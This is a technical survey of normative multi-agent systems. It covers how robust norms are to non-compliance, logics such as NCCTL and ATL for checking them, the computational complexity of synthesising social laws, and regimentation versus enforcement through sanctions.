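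A designer who knows in advance that a group of agents, C, is reliable may also want a norm for which C is sufficient. Ågotnes and colleagues state that deciding whether such a norm exists is Σ2p-complete. The definition has the right form for this class because it requires one norm that works for every group containing C. Their proof starts from questions of the form "is there a choice for x such that for every choice for y …?", with the reliable agents representing the variables in x and the other agents representing those in y.

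But the problem, as defined, is in NP. Suppose that a norm η works whenever the reliable agents, C, comply. Removing every prohibition on agents outside C leaves a norm, η ↾ C, that still secures the objective, because η had to work even if only C complied. This norm restricts only C, so it works whether or not the others comply. The designer therefore needs to consider only norms that restrict reliable agents, and can verify a proposed one with a single CTL check. The problem is also NP-hard because, if all agents are reliable, it is the ordinary problem of finding an effective norm. So it is NP-complete, and cannot also be Σ2p-complete unless NP = Σ2p.

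This shortcut works only if the designer knows which agents are reliable. If the norm must work whenever any half of the agents comply, the designer cannot leave the unreliable ones unrestricted, and the question keeps its Σ2p form.

### Counting the agents that comply

Designers of large systems often know roughly how many agents will fail but not which ones. A norm is *k-sufficient* if it achieves its objective whenever any k or more agents comply, and *k-necessary* if it achieves its objective only when at least k comply. A norm with both properties is *k-robust*, so its success depends only on how many agents comply. A norm's *resilience* is the largest number of defectors it can tolerate, whichever agents they are.

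The table applies these terms to three versions of the computer room.

| Version | The objective holds if | Smallest k for which the norm is k-sufficient | Largest k for which it is k-necessary | k-robust? | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | a, b, and c or d comply | 4 | 3 | for no k | 0 |
| Agent a has left | at least two of b, c and d comply | 2 | 2 | for k = 2 | 1 |
| All four agents need only a PC | at least two agents comply | 2 | 2 | for k = 2 | 2 |

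In the second version, nobody competes with b for the printer. The remaining conflict is over the scanners, and one defector can keep only one of the two. In the third version, two defectors can keep two PCs, and the other two agents share the third.

The original norm has a resilience of 0 because it fails if a or b defects. It still works if c alone or d alone defects, so the 0 makes it look more fragile than it is. In such a case, the designer learns more from the list of sufficient groups than from the number.

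Deciding whether a norm is k-sufficient is coNP-complete, as is deciding whether it is k-necessary. For universal objectives, testing whether a given group is sufficient takes only one check, but k-sufficiency remains hard. Suppose the objective is to keep intruders out of a vault that can only be reached through a series of gates, each with two guards. A gate opens if either of its guards breaks the rule, and otherwise the intruder ends up at a safe dead end. An intruder can therefore reach the vault if at least one guard at every gate disobeys. If we draw each guard as a point and each gate as a line between its two guards, finding the smallest group of guards whose disobedience opens every gate is the vertex cover problem, which is NP-hard. So it is hard to determine how many guards can disobey, whoever they are, before an intruder can reach the vault.

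The problem is hard because there can be many groups to check, so it is manageable when the number of defectors is small. With 20 agents and a universal objective, a designer who wants to tolerate any two defectors has to check only the 190 possible pairs.

The recent paper *Social Laws for Multi-agent Coordination in Stochastic Environments*, by Fernandez, Probine and colleagues, uses "robust" for a different property. It covers systems in which actions have random effects and agents collect rewards, and it assumes that everyone obeys the law. Each agent plans optimally as if the others followed some default behaviour, such as standing still. The law is α-robust if every agent then gets at least a fraction α of the reward it planned for. Suppose two agents on a two-by-two grid want to swap opposite corners and get nothing if they collide. Without a law, neither can guarantee itself any reward,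 but both arrive if the law lets them move only clockwise. α measures how much obedient agents lose by getting in one another's way, while k-robustness concerns the damage from disobedience. A high α does not make a law good, as Fernandez and colleagues note. A speed limit of 10 miles an hour, for example, would prevent nearly all interference but leave every driver with little to gain.

### Stating robustness in a logic

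Ågotnes and colleagues define a logic, Norm Compliance CTL (NCCTL), in which a designer can state each of these properties in one line and have a computer check it. NCCTL adds two operators to CTL. The formula ⟨P⟩φ means that the compliance of some group with property P makes φ true, and [P]φ means that the compliance of every group with property P makes φ true. The property P can refer to a group's members or its size. For example, supseteq(C) holds for groups that include all of C, geq(k) for groups of at least k agents, and ceq(k) for groups of exactly k.

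In the table, A is the group of all agents and n is their number. The last column applies each formula to the original computer room.

| Property | Formula | In the computer room |
|---|---|---|
| The norm is effective | ⟨eq(A)⟩φ | true |
| C is sufficient | [supseteq(C)]φ | true for C = {a, b, c} |
| C is necessary | [¬supseteq(C)]¬φ | true for C = {a, b} |
| The norm is k-sufficient | [geq(k)]φ | true only for k = 4 |
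| The norm is k-necessary | [¬geq(k)]¬φ | true for k up to 3 |
| The norm is k-robust | [geq(k)]φ ∧ [¬geq(k)]¬φ | false for every k |
| The resilience is k | [geq(n − k)]φ ∧ ⟨ceq(n − k − 1)⟩¬φ | true for k = 0 |
| Any defection ruins the norm | ⟨eq(A)⟩φ ∧ [subset(A)]¬φ | false |

Some safety requirements can't be expressed as a list of key agents or as a number of agents. Ågotnes and colleagues give the example of a plant that will not overheat as long as at least one sensor works and either a relief valve or the automatic shutdown works. In NCCTL, the designer writes this condition as a property P and checks [P]φ ∧ [¬P]¬φ, which holds when the groups with property P are exactly those whose compliance secures the objective. For the computer room, P is "includes a and b, and at least one of c and d". A suitable P always exists, since it can list the groups that work, but the list may be exponentially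 long. Checking whether a given P is correct is again coNP-complete.

NCCTL can also express that agents begin to comply at different times. The formula ⟨C⟩A○A○⟨D⟩φ means that φ will hold if C complies from the start and D joins after two steps. But NCCTL cannot express that agents later stop complying, so a designer cannot use it to describe a sensor that works for three steps and then fails.

*NORMC*, by Kaźmierczak, Pedersen and Ågotnes, presents a program that checks NCCTL formulas. They built it for teaching and research, and chose clarity over speed. For each group with the required property, the program deletes the transitions that the norm forbids to that group, then checks the rest of the formula as in CTL. Their model of the computer room has 62,500 states and 470,596 transitions. Each state records whether each of the six items is free or belongs to one of four agents, and which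 agent's turn it is. The number of possible groups doubles with each added agent, from 16 with four agents to more than a billion with thirty. Kaźmierczak and colleagues argue that people can easily misjudge even small examples without such a tool, and they used theirs to find an error in a published case study.

### How much a norm depends on one agent

Whether an agent is necessary is only a rough guide to its influence. In the computer room, neither c nor d is necessary, but the norm fails if both defect, so each has some influence. *Power in Normative Systems* (Ågotnes, van der Hoek, Tennenholtz and Wooldridge, 2009) measures this influence with two indices from the study of voting. A designer can use these indices to find bottlenecks and spread responsibility more evenly.

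An agent's *Banzhaf score* is the number of groups of other agents that fail to secure the objective alone but succeed if the agent joins them. Dividing this score by 2ⁿ⁻¹, the number of groups of other agents, gives the Banzhaf index. The *Shapley–Shubik index* is based on every order in which the agents could begin to comply, one at a time. An agent's index is the fraction of these orders in which the objective becomes true when that agent joins.

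Suppose, for example, that three agents pass one resource around. Agent 1 has it at the start and can keep it or lend it to agent 2 or 3. A borrower can keep it or return it to agent 1. The norm forbids every agent to keep it. With p₁ for "agent 1 has the resource", the objective is

φ = A○¬p₁ ∧ E○A○p₁

In words, agent 1 is certain to lend the resource and may lend it to someone who is certain to return it in the next step. The first part requires agent 1 to comply, and the second requires at least one borrower to do so. The groups that secure the objective are therefore {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {1, 2, 3}.

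| Agent | Groups that succeed only if it joins | Banzhaf score | Banzhaf index | Orders in which it is decisive | Shapley–Shubik index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {2}, {3}, {2, 3} | 3 | 3/4 | 4 of 6 | 2/3 |
| 2 | {1} | 1 | 1/4 | 1 of 6 | 1/6 |
| 3 | {1} | 1 | 1/4 | 1 of 6 | 1/6 |

Agent 1 is decisive whenever it does not comply first. Agent 2 is decisive only in the order 1, 2, 3, and agent 3 only in the order 1, 3, 2.

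In the computer room, a and b each have a Banzhaf score of 3, and c and d each have a score of 1. The Shapley–Shubik index is 5/12 for a and b, and 1/12 for c and d.

The Banzhaf index gives every group of other agents the same weight, as if each agent tossed a coin to decide whether to comply. This can mislead a designer who expects nearly everyone to comply. By the index, a is decisive in 3/8 of cases and c in 1/8. But if each agent independently complies with 99 per cent probability, a is decisive about 99 per cent of the time and c only about 1 per cent.

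The Shapley–Shubik index has a different weakness when more compliance can destroy the objective. The objective may then become true several times in one ordering of the agents, or never. The indices therefore need not add up to 1, so we cannot read them as shares of responsibility.

Computing these indices is #P-complete in general, so it is as hard as counting the truth assignments that make a propositional formula true. We can adapt the chain of forks to show this. The helper agent d gets a forbidden move at the end of the chain, to a state marked z, and the objective gains the condition ¬E◇z, which requires d to comply. Adding d to a group of other agents then makes the objective true exactly when the group's choices make Ψ true, so d's Banzhaf score is the number of assignments that make Ψ true.

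In some cases the answer is easy to find:

- An agent that the norm does not restrict has an index of 0.
- If the norm is k-robust for some k from 1 to n, all agents are equally important, and each has a Shapley–Shubik index of 1/n.
- If there are few agents, a computer can check every group. Ten agents form only 1,024.

A designer can also estimate the Banzhaf index from a random sample of groups. With 10,000 groups, the estimate is usually within one percentage point of the true value.

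### What agents can achieve if others obey or disobey

In NCCTL, an agent chooses only whether to comply. But an agent that complies may still have several permitted moves, and what it can achieve with them depends on whether the others comply. Knobbout and Dastani extend ATL to express this. Their formula ⟨⟨A⟨ω, ω′⟩⟩⟩◇φ means that a group A has a strategy of compliance type ω that eventually brings about φ, provided that the other agents' behaviour is of type ω′. The types are the seven kinds of compliance mentioned earlier. Three are forms of obedience, three are forms of disobedience, and the seventh places no condition on the agents.

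In the example of the two trains and the tunnel, neither train can make sure that both get through safely if nothing is assumed about the other. Train 1 can do so by waiting if train 2 is certain to obey the rule that it must not wait, or by going at once if train 2 is certain to disobey and wait. So a train that always disobeys can be as useful to train 1 as one that always obeys, because train 1 only needs to know what train 2 will do.

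Train 2 risks a crash if it obeys. Disobeying keeps a safe outcome possible but may leave both trains waiting. The trains can crash even if each obeys every rule that addresses it individually, because only the joint rule forbids them to enter together. A designer who assumes that each train will obey its own rules may therefore overlook this danger.

An agent sometimes cannot avoid a violation, whichever action it chooses. Knobbout and Dastani judge compliance as an observer would who sees the transition but not the action behind it. A transition counts as a violation if a forbidden action could have caused it. In one of their examples, agent 1 may not choose action 1, but agent 2 has an action that leads to the same next state whatever agent 1 chooses, so agent 2 can make agent 1 a violator at will.

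Knobbout and Dastani distinguish three levels of protection against being forced into a violation. A set of norms is *weakly self-supporting* if no group can force the remaining agents into a violation, though an agent may still have to guess what the others will do. It is *strongly self-supporting* if every group always has a strategy that is certain to avoid a violation, though an agent may need to study the whole system to find its safe action. It is *unconditionally self-supporting* if agents are safe as long as they avoid the forbidden actions, and only then can an agent rely on the list of prohibitions. Knobbout and Dastani suggest that agents may want to know the level before they decide whether to join a system.

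To check these formulas, Knobbout and Dastani build a larger system in which each state also records the previous one, which shows whether the last step broke a rule. They add one state that counts as a win for the group A and another that counts as a loss. If A departs from its own compliance type, the play moves to the losing state, and if only the other agents depart from theirs, it moves to the winning state. The computer then checks an ordinary ATL formula in this system. The whole procedure takes time polynomial in the number of transitions, the number of rules and the length of the formula, although the number of transitions may itself grow exponentially with the number of agents. Simply deleting the transitions that an assumption rules out would not work, because it can leave none. In the tunnel, no pair of moves breaks both rules at once, so assuming that the trains break both would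 remove every transition.

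## Designing norms for a stated objective

If a designer can count on the agents to comply, the remaining task is to find a norm that achieves the objective. Norm synthesis automates this task, producing a suitable norm for a given system and objective or reporting that none exists. The agents' goals no longer matter, but the problem is still hard, since finding a norm is NP-complete even for one agent with one goal. It is harder still if the norm may depend on the past, or if the objective concerns what groups of agents can bring about over time.

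### From useful laws to objectives in ATL

Shoham and Tennenholtz single out certain *focal* states, in which an agent may start or finish a task. Their law is a list of pairs of an action and a condition, and no agent may take the action where the condition holds. The law is useful if every agent can get from any focal state to any other, whatever the other agents do within the law.

Each ban in such a law keeps an agent out of the others' way but also removes a move that the agent itself may need. No agent can rely on a clear route if there are too few bans, and some agent has no route at all if there are too many. Adding a ban to a law that fails may therefore repair it or make it worse, so a designer can't settle the bans one at a time. The problem is NP-complete for this reason, although Shoham and Tennenholtz also identify conditions under which it takes only polynomial time.

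One practical response is to search for a suitable law, as *Automated Synthesis of Social Laws in STRIPS* does for systems written in STRIPS, a language that describes actions by their preconditions and effects. A program checks whether agents under a candidate law can achieve their goals without interfering with one another. If the check fails, the details help choose the next candidate.

Van der Hoek, Roberts and Wooldridge generalised the problem in *Social laws in alternating time* by letting the objective be any ATL formula. One such objective is usefulness, which requires that whenever agent i is in a focal state, it has a strategy for reaching each of the others. They distinguish *effectiveness* (whether a given law achieves the objective), *feasibility* (whether any law does) and *synthesis* (producing such a law). Deciding effectiveness takes one check of an ATL formula on the system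 as restricted by the law, while feasibility is NP-complete.

Deciding feasibility takes polynomial time if the objective is to keep a simple fact true at all times, such as "the two trains are not both in the tunnel". The algorithm starts with the set of states where the fact is true. It then repeatedly removes any state from which no combination of actions leads to a state still in the set. If every initial state of the system remains, a law can keep the fact true by prescribing, in each remaining state, one combination of actions that leads to a state in the set. Such a law may dictate every action of every agent. If any initial state has been removed, no law can achieve the objective.

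### Choosing among norms that work

A law that dictates every move defeats the purpose of letting agents plan for themselves. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (1998), in *Minimal Social Laws*, propose choosing a useful law that constrains the agents as little as possible, so that an agent that acquires a new ability or aim has the most room to adapt without interfering with the others.

Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (2000), in *Choosing Social Laws for Multi-Agent Systems*, add simplicity as a second aim, meaning that agents should need few capabilities to follow the law. This can conflict with the aim of restricting agents as little as possible. On the grid of robots, the single snaking route requires no sensing but forbids almost every other movement. The law of one-way streets allows many more movements, but each robot must be able to sense its neighbours.

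"As little as possible" can mean that no ban is superfluous or that no other working norm has fewer bans. In the resource example, both η₁ and η₆ ensure that agent 2 always gets the resource again. η₆ contains the ban in η₁ and one more, so it meets neither definition. For a universal objective, a computer can find superfluous bans quickly by lifting each one in turn and checking whether the objective still holds. If lifting one ban makes the objective false, lifting more can't make it true again. For an objective that mixes "all paths" and "some path", lifting two bans together may keep the objective true even if lifting either alone makes it false, so the computer may have to try exponentially many combinations.

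If a system has established ways of working, the designer may care more about how much a law disrupts them. Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge (2012), in *Conservative Social Laws*, argue that people more readily accept and adopt a law that changes the status quo as little as the objective allows.

In *Optimal Social Laws*, Ågotnes and Wooldridge (2010) let the designer have several objectives of different value and attach a cost to imposing a law. Suppose that, in the resource example, the designer gains 5 if agent 1 always gets the resource again and another 5 if agent 2 does. If each ban costs 2, η₁ yields 5 − 2 = 3 and turn-taking yields 10 − 4 = 6, so turn-taking is best. If each ban costs 6, both norms yield less than zero and the designer should impose nothing. These numbers can be added because they all come from one designer on one scale, unlike the agents' goal levels. Deciding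 whether some norm yields at least a given amount is NP-complete, since ordinary synthesis is the case with one objective and no costs. If only the agents know what a law costs them, the designer can hold an auction, as in *A Truthful Multiunit Profit-Optimal Mechanism for Synthesizing Social Laws* (2026).

### Norms with a memory

All the norms so far are *static*, meaning that the same bans apply whenever the system returns to a state. Huang, Ruan and colleagues (2016), in *Normative Multiagent Systems*, show that static norms can make a simple objective unreachable. In their example, one producer makes one item at a time, and two consumers keep asking for it. The objective is to guarantee that every request is eventually met.

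When both consumers are waiting, a static norm can forbid serving consumer 1, forbid serving consumer 2, or forbid neither. Either ban leaves one consumer waiting forever, and without a ban the producer may serve the same consumer every time. No static norm achieves the objective, because the state shows who is waiting but not whom the producer served last. Turn-taking works as a static norm in the resource example only because the state shows who has the resource.

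A *dynamic* norm has a memory of its own. Huang and colleagues define it as a tuple ⟨Q, δₙ, δᵤ, q₀⟩, where

- Q is a set of normative states, and q₀ is the one in which the norm starts;
- δₙ(s, q) is the set of joint actions that the norm forbids when the system is in state s and the norm is in state q;
- δᵤ(q, s) is the next normative state when the system moves to s.

A static norm has only one normative state. Two are enough for the producer. It must serve consumer 1 in the first state and consumer 2 in the second, and the norm switches between the two states after each round. The system under the norm is again an ordinary structure, whose states are the pairs (s, q).

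**Theorem.** Deciding whether a system has a dynamic norm that achieves a given CTL objective is EXPTIME-complete.

The upper bound uses tree automata. If the system has a single starting state, it unfolds into an infinite tree with that state at the root, where the children of each node are the states that can come next. Each node stands for one history up to that moment. A static norm must make the same choice at every node that shows the same state. A dynamic norm can treat each node separately, so it is a way of pruning the tree that leaves at least one branch at every node.

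A tree automaton is a finite machine that reads such a tree from the root downwards. At each node, its rules specify which of its states it may pass to the children, and it accepts the tree if it can continue in this way forever. The argument has four steps:

1. Build an automaton that accepts exactly the prunings of the system's tree. It keeps the branches that a norm cuts but marks them as blank, and a small change to the objective φ makes the formula ignore blank nodes.
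2. Build a second automaton that accepts exactly the trees in which φ is true. Its size can be exponential in k · |φ|, where k is the largest number of branches at a node and |φ| is the length of the formula.
3. Combine the two into a product automaton, which accepts a tree only if both do. It accepts some tree exactly if a suitable norm exists.
4. Test whether the product accepts anything. This takes time quadratic in its size, and therefore exponential time overall.

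If the product accepts at least one tree, it accepts one that a finite machine can generate. A designer can use that machine's states as the normative states, and so never needs more than exponentially many normative states.

The printed proof has two errors, which can be fixed without changing the result. First, it uses the automaton for ¬φ and checks whether the product is empty, but an empty product would mean that *every* norm achieves φ. Second, it allows a norm to cut any branches as long as one remains. But a norm forbids joint actions, so if one action has several possible outcomes, the norm must either keep or cut all the branches that depend on that action alone.

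Huang and colleagues prove the lower bound by building a system that imitates a Turing machine with a tape of limited length. At some steps the machine needs only one successful continuation, and at others every continuation must succeed. Deciding whether such a machine accepts an empty tape is EXPTIME-complete. The system's state records the machine's internal state and head position, but not the tape's contents. A single agent announces which symbol is under the head and makes the choices where one success is enough, while the environment makes the others. The objective requires every announcement to match what the machine last wrote in that cell, and every path to end in acceptance.

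A norm can achieve this only by forbidding all the wrong announcements, so its states must record the contents of the whole tape. With two symbols and m cells, there are 2ᵐ possible contents. The complexity therefore comes from how much memory a norm may need. If the designer allows only a small number of normative states, say ten, the problem is in NP again, because the norm is short and a computer can check φ on the pairs (s, q) in polynomial time.

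Memory also makes a norm harder for newcomers to recognise, since they see the system's state but not the norm's. Huang and colleagues consider a new consumer who knows that the producer follows either a rota or a first-come, first-served queue. If every consumer asks again as soon as it receives its item, the two norms produce identical sequences and the newcomer can't tell them apart. If the newcomer is allowed to withdraw a request and make a new one, it can find out which norm is in force, because doing this sends it to the back of a queue but doesn't change its turn in a rota.

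An algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether a newcomer will recognise the norm under *any* behaviour the newcomer chooses. It searches for two infinite histories, one under the actual norm and one under another candidate, that look the same to the newcomer. Deciding whether *some* behaviour would reveal the norm is PSPACE-complete, because the algorithm has to track all the histories that fit what the newcomer has seen.

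### Objectives about what groups can do

CTL objectives describe what may or must happen, but a designer might also want to guarantee an ability to one group of agents or deny it to another. In *Automatic Synthesis of Dynamic Norms for Multi-Agent Systems*, Alechina, De Giacomo and colleagues (2022) state objectives in ATL\*, which extends ATL as CTL\* extends CTL. They assume nothing about the agents' goals, since the designer of an open system seldom knows them.

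Two kinds of objective are strategic permissions and strategic prohibitions. A *strategic permission* requires that a group have a strategy for achieving something. For example, each ambulance can park in its own bay whenever it is ready. A *strategic prohibition* requires that a group have no strategy for achieving something, such as a gang of young offenders organising a road race. Banning everyone from driving fast would prevent the race, but it would also stop ambulances from driving fast. Banning only the gang avoids this problem.

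Their norms are finite machines that read the current state and return a list of forbidden actions for each agent. In one example, agent 2 can make work for agent 1 by sending a request, and agent 1 should be able to rest for two steps whenever work arrives. The norm has to count: after each request, agent 2 must wait for two steps before sending another. (The norm printed in the paper starts the ban one step too late.)

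To find a norm, Alechina and colleagues add an agent 0 that can only forbid the other agents' actions, an idea inspired by Perelli's work on enforcing equilibria. A norm is then a strategy for agent 0, so a suitable norm exists exactly if agent 0 has a strategy under which the objective holds. In the game as printed, a ban takes effect only at the following step, so agent 0 can't respond to the current state. Giving agent 0 its own turn before each step removes the delay. In ordinary ATL\*, a strategy stops applying once the formula introduces another group's strategy. Alechina and colleagues therefore check the objective in a version of the logic in which agent 0's strategy stays in force.

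The time this takes depends on how often the question switches between "there is" and "for all":

- For a permission, there must be a norm and a strategy for the group that succeeds against all strategies of the others. This has one switch, and the method takes doubly exponential time (2EXPTIME).
- For a prohibition, there must be a norm such that, for every strategy of the group, there is a history in which the others thwart it. This has two switches, and the method takes triply exponential time (3EXPTIME).
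- If the prohibition applies to all agents together, nobody is left to thwart them. One switch disappears, and the time is doubly exponential again.

These are upper bounds. Alechina and colleagues conjecture that their general bound is tight but leave the proof open.

Designing a norm for a single permission or prohibition is much easier than these bounds suggest. The designer only needs to find one history in which ambulances park as they should, or one without a road race, which takes only polynomial memory. A norm can then dictate every move so that only this history is possible. A designer who asks for a single ability may therefore get a norm that removes every choice, and Alechina and colleagues name the synthesis of minimally constraining norms as a topic for future work. The hard cases combine several requirements that no single history can satisfy, such as giving each of two groups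 the power to decide something for itself.

Sometimes the designer should remove norms rather than add new ones. If k norms are in force, there are 2ᵏ possible subsets to keep, and a computer can check whether each one meets the objective. This problem is 2EXPTIME-complete in the length of the ATL\* formula that expresses the objective, because checking a single subset is already that hard.

### Laws with conditions, and changes that add actions

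A static norm can be a list of bans for individual states, but people usually write rules with conditions. Galimullin and Kuijer (2024), in *Synthesizing Social Laws with ATL Conditions*, study laws under which agent i may take action a in exactly the states where a formula φ is true. The formula can be about abilities. For example, a law may allow a robot to enter a corridor only where it can guarantee getting out again. Two laws can be combined so that an action is legal if both allow it, if either does, or if the second allows it once the first is in force.

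Deciding whether a suitable law exists remains NP-complete, even if the designer needs several laws at once. The main difficulty in the proof is that a law must be short to serve as a short proof of a "yes", but the definition doesn't limit the length of its conditions. Galimullin and Kuijer show that if any formula distinguishes two states, some formula of polynomial size does. The condition for an action can then be an "or" of descriptions of the states in which the agent may take it, which keeps the whole law to polynomial size. States that no formula can distinguish aren't a problem, because no law of this kind could treat them differently.

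Norms only remove possibilities, so if agent 2 has no way to get the resource, a designer who wants to make E◇p₂ true has to give some agent a new action. Galimullin and colleagues' logic for granting and revoking actions covers both kinds of change. It uses formulas to specify which states to change, so it cannot directly copy a norm that names individual states, but one can still translate into it the question of whether a norm on a finite system is effective. *Changing the Rules of the Game* (Galimullin, Gladyshev and colleagues, 2025) extends ATL to verify and synthesise more general changes to a system's structure.

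### Laws for a single encounter

Shi and Naumov simplify the system instead of the norm. All agents act once, at the same time, and the designer lists the outcomes to prohibit. A law is a set of banned actions, and it is useful if every prohibited outcome includes at least one banned action. This is the vertex cover problem from the example of guards and gates, with actions as points and prohibited outcomes as lines, except that a line can now join as many points as there are agents, which makes the drawing a *hypergraph*. Each problem can be translated into the other, so hardness results and algorithms carry over.

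The three factories on a river must each dump on one day in every three, and the three prohibited outcomes are those in which they all dump on the same day. A law that assigns each factory its own day bans six actions, but it is enough to ban factory a from dumping on day 1, b on day 2, and c on day 3. No useful law has fewer than three bans, because no two prohibited outcomes share an action and so each requires a separate ban.

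Checking whether a law is useful, and whether it contains a superfluous ban, takes polynomial time, but finding a law with the fewest bans is NP-hard. A simple approximate method goes through the prohibited outcomes and, whenever none of the actions in an outcome is banned yet, bans them all. Every useful law must ban at least one action from each of these groups, and the groups do not overlap, so with n agents the result has at most n times the necessary number of bans. If P ≠ NP and the Unique Games Conjecture holds, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a factor below n by any fixed amount. (The conjecture states that certain constraint problems are hard even to approximate.)

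This simple method, applied to the factories from scratch, bans all nine actions and leaves no factory a legal day. Shi and Naumov avoid this by starting from a useful law and only lifting bans, so any agent that has a legal action under the starting law keeps it. Lifting unnecessary bans one at a time reduces the law with assigned days from six bans to three.

A ban in this model applies to every agent that has the action. Suppose two agents each show heads or tails and must not match. The only useful law then bans both heads and tails for both agents. To avoid this, the designer has to treat "heads for agent 1" and "heads for agent 2" as different actions. This means the two agents are no longer treated equally, much as a traffic light stops one road to let the other go.

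Shi and Naumov also consider the weaker aim of ensuring that someone is responsible if a prohibited outcome occurs. They call a law *gap-free* if, in every such outcome, either somebody broke the law or somebody who obeyed it could have prevented the outcome alone. For the factories, banning a from dumping on day 1 is enough. Factories b and c can then each save the fish by choosing day 1. If the fish die on day 1, a broke the law, and if they die on another day, b and c both failed to use a safe option. With no law, nobody has a safe option, so nobody is responsible.

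A gap-free law leaves the factories free to negotiate but no longer guarantees that the fish survive. To find one with few bans, the algorithm considers each action that could become safe for some agent and looks for a small set of bans that makes it safe. This guarantees the same factor of n, and under the same assumptions, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a factor of n − 1 − ε for any fixed ε > 0.

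### Many agents of the same kind

In an anonymous game structure, only the number of agents who choose each action matters. *Big, but not unruly* proves that checking a norm in such a structure takes time polynomial in the number of agents if the number of actions is fixed, even if the norm bans different actions for different agents. Searching for a norm stays in NP relative to this shorter description, because a norm only has to list the banned actions for each agent in each state.

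One example shows why a norm may need to treat similar agents differently. Each agent works on one of two tasks. The first succeeds if 80 to 90 per cent of the agents choose it, and the second if 20 to 60 per cent do, so both succeed only with a split of exactly 80 to 20. Suppose that 60 per cent of the agents can coordinate with one another and see what the rest are doing. If the other 40 per cent all choose the second task, the first fails whatever the coordinated group does. A norm can prevent this by obliging half of those outsiders to choose the first task. The other half can still choose either task, and the coordinated group can adjust its own choices to reach the 80 to 20 split.

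### Norms from recorded behaviour

All these methods need a model of the system. *The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision* (Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues, 2021) starts instead from recorded histories, each labelled with whether the objective was met. This suits objectives that can't themselves be rules. For example, drivers don't directly control whether they collide, but the records may show that collisions happen at very high speed, which suggests a speed limit.

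Each norm here has a condition, a prohibited situation and a deadline. A history violates the norm if the prohibited situation occurs when the condition has held and the deadline has not yet passed. The task is to find a norm that every bad history violates and no good history violates. Such a norm does not always exist. If the only good history is s₁, s₂, s₃ and the only bad one is s₁, s₁, s₂, s₃, no norm of this form separates them, because these norms cannot depend on how many times s₁ occurs.

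Deciding whether a separating norm exists is NP-complete. The proof encodes a SAT formula in the histories. Each variable xᵢ has two states, uᵢ for "true" and vᵢ for "false", and some of the histories force exactly one of them to count as a deadline. Two other states, s and t, must serve as the condition and the prohibited situation. Each clause of the formula becomes a good history that runs from s to t through the states for its three literals. This history complies with the norm only if one of those states is a deadline, meaning the clause is true. The problem is also NP-complete for obligations, as is the problem of changing an existing norm as little as possible to fit the records.

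A norm that fits the records may not achieve the objective once it is in force. The method finds what separated good histories from bad ones in the records, while the other approaches examine every history that remains possible under the norm. For example, agents may respond to a speed limit in a way that appears in none of the records.

### The problems side by side

The last column of the table gives the difficulty of deciding whether a suitable norm exists, except in the row for Shi and Naumov, where it is the difficulty of finding the fewest bans.

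| Source | Model | Kind of norm | Objective | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoham and Tennenholtz | Agents that move between states | Static, with conditions | Every agent can travel between focal states | NP-complete |
| Van der Hoek and colleagues | Concurrent game structure | Static, with bans listed by state | ATL | NP-complete; polynomial for plain facts |
| Galimullin and Kuijer | Concurrent game structure | Static, with ATL conditions | ATL, extended with laws | NP-complete |
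| Huang and colleagues | States with joint actions | Dynamic | CTL | EXPTIME-complete |
| Alechina and colleagues | Concurrent game with norms | Dynamic | ATL\* | Permissions in 2EXPTIME, prohibitions in 3EXPTIME |
| Dell'Anna and colleagues | Recorded histories | Condition, prohibition or obligation, deadline | Labels on the histories | NP-complete |
| Shi and Naumov | One simultaneous move | Banned actions, the same for all | No prohibited outcome | NP-hard; within a factor of n in polynomial time |

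The two highest entries have different causes. With CTL objectives, the norm's memory makes the problem hard, and limiting that memory lowers the complexity to NP. With ATL\* objectives, such a limit would not help as much, because even checking a finished norm is 2EXPTIME-complete. A designer who can state the objective in ATL avoids this 2EXPTIME-complete check.

### Norms written while the system runs

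A designer may have neither a model nor a set of records. *Online automated synthesis of compact normative systems* (Morales and colleagues, 2015) presents algorithms that create norms while the system is running. When the agents' behaviour leads to an undesirable state, the algorithms add a norm against the actions that led there, and they are designed to keep the set of norms compact. Alechina and colleagues note that this is more feasible than designing norms in advance when the state space is unknown. However, some conflicts have to occur before the algorithms can respond. That is acceptable in a simulation or a warehouse with slow robots, but much less so where the first collision may be fatal.

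## Changing incentives with sanctions and payments

A norm that would achieve the designer's objective if agents followed it can still fail because some agent gains by breaking it, as happens with turn-taking in the resource example. To make such a norm work, the designer has to change the game by removing the forbidden moves, punishing agents that make them, or paying agents to give them up.

### Preventing violations or making them unprofitable

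Grossi and colleagues distinguish *regimentation*, which makes a violation impossible, from *enforcement*, which leaves it possible but makes it a bad choice. They describe both as changes to a game in which players move in turn and each ending has payoffs. In their example, a robot arm stacks blocks and must not move a block that has others on top. In the original game, the arm's payoff is 1 if it breaks this rule and 0 if it obeys.

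Regimentation deletes every move that leads to a violation. It carries out K † η literally, so the arm can no longer lift such a block and has no decision to make about complying. Enforcement keeps all the moves but changes the payoffs so that some lawful ending gives the agent a higher payoff than any violation does. For example, the arm can still break the rule, but it now gets 0 for doing so and 1 for obeying. With several players this condition may not be enough, because the others may keep an agent from reaching the lawful ending with its highest payoff.

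Regimentation makes behaviour more predictable, but it isn't always possible. A library, for example, can't make late returns impossible. Regimentation also prevents breaches that the designer would have welcomed in unforeseen circumstances. For actions with uncertain results, Grossi and colleagues suggest a compromise where the system lets the agent act, then undoes the action if the result is a violation. If a rule forbids throwing a six, regimentation would have to prevent every throw of the die, but a system that can undo actions only has to cancel the sixes. This works better for database updates than for collisions between robots, which are harder to reverse.

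In most systems, someone has to impose the sanctions. Grossi and colleagues add an enforcer, who sees what the arm did and then punishes or rewards it. The enforcer has a duty to punish violations and reward obedience, but may neglect this duty. If the enforcer gets 1 for doing its duty and 0 for neglecting it, the payoffs are as follows, with the arm's payoff listed first.

| | Enforcer does its duty | Enforcer neglects its duty |
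|---|---|---|
| **Arm obeys** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Arm breaks the rule** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

In this table's only equilibrium, the arm and the enforcer both do what they should. But the table leaves out an enforcer that punishes whatever the arm does. Against it, the arm gets 0 either way, so it loses nothing by breaking the rule. The enforcer then gets 1 for punishing a real violation, so this is an equilibrium too. To exclude it, the designer has to assume that the enforcer would also choose its best response to moves the arm does not make, a stricter condition called subgame perfection.

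Someone must also ensure that the enforcer gets its 1 or 0. Each layer of enforcers needs its own norms, which must be enforced in turn. According to Grossi and colleagues, the chain ends only at a level where violations are impossible or sanctions follow automatically. They also mention Boella and van der Torre's proposal to have enforcers control one another, which works if the enforcers do not collude.

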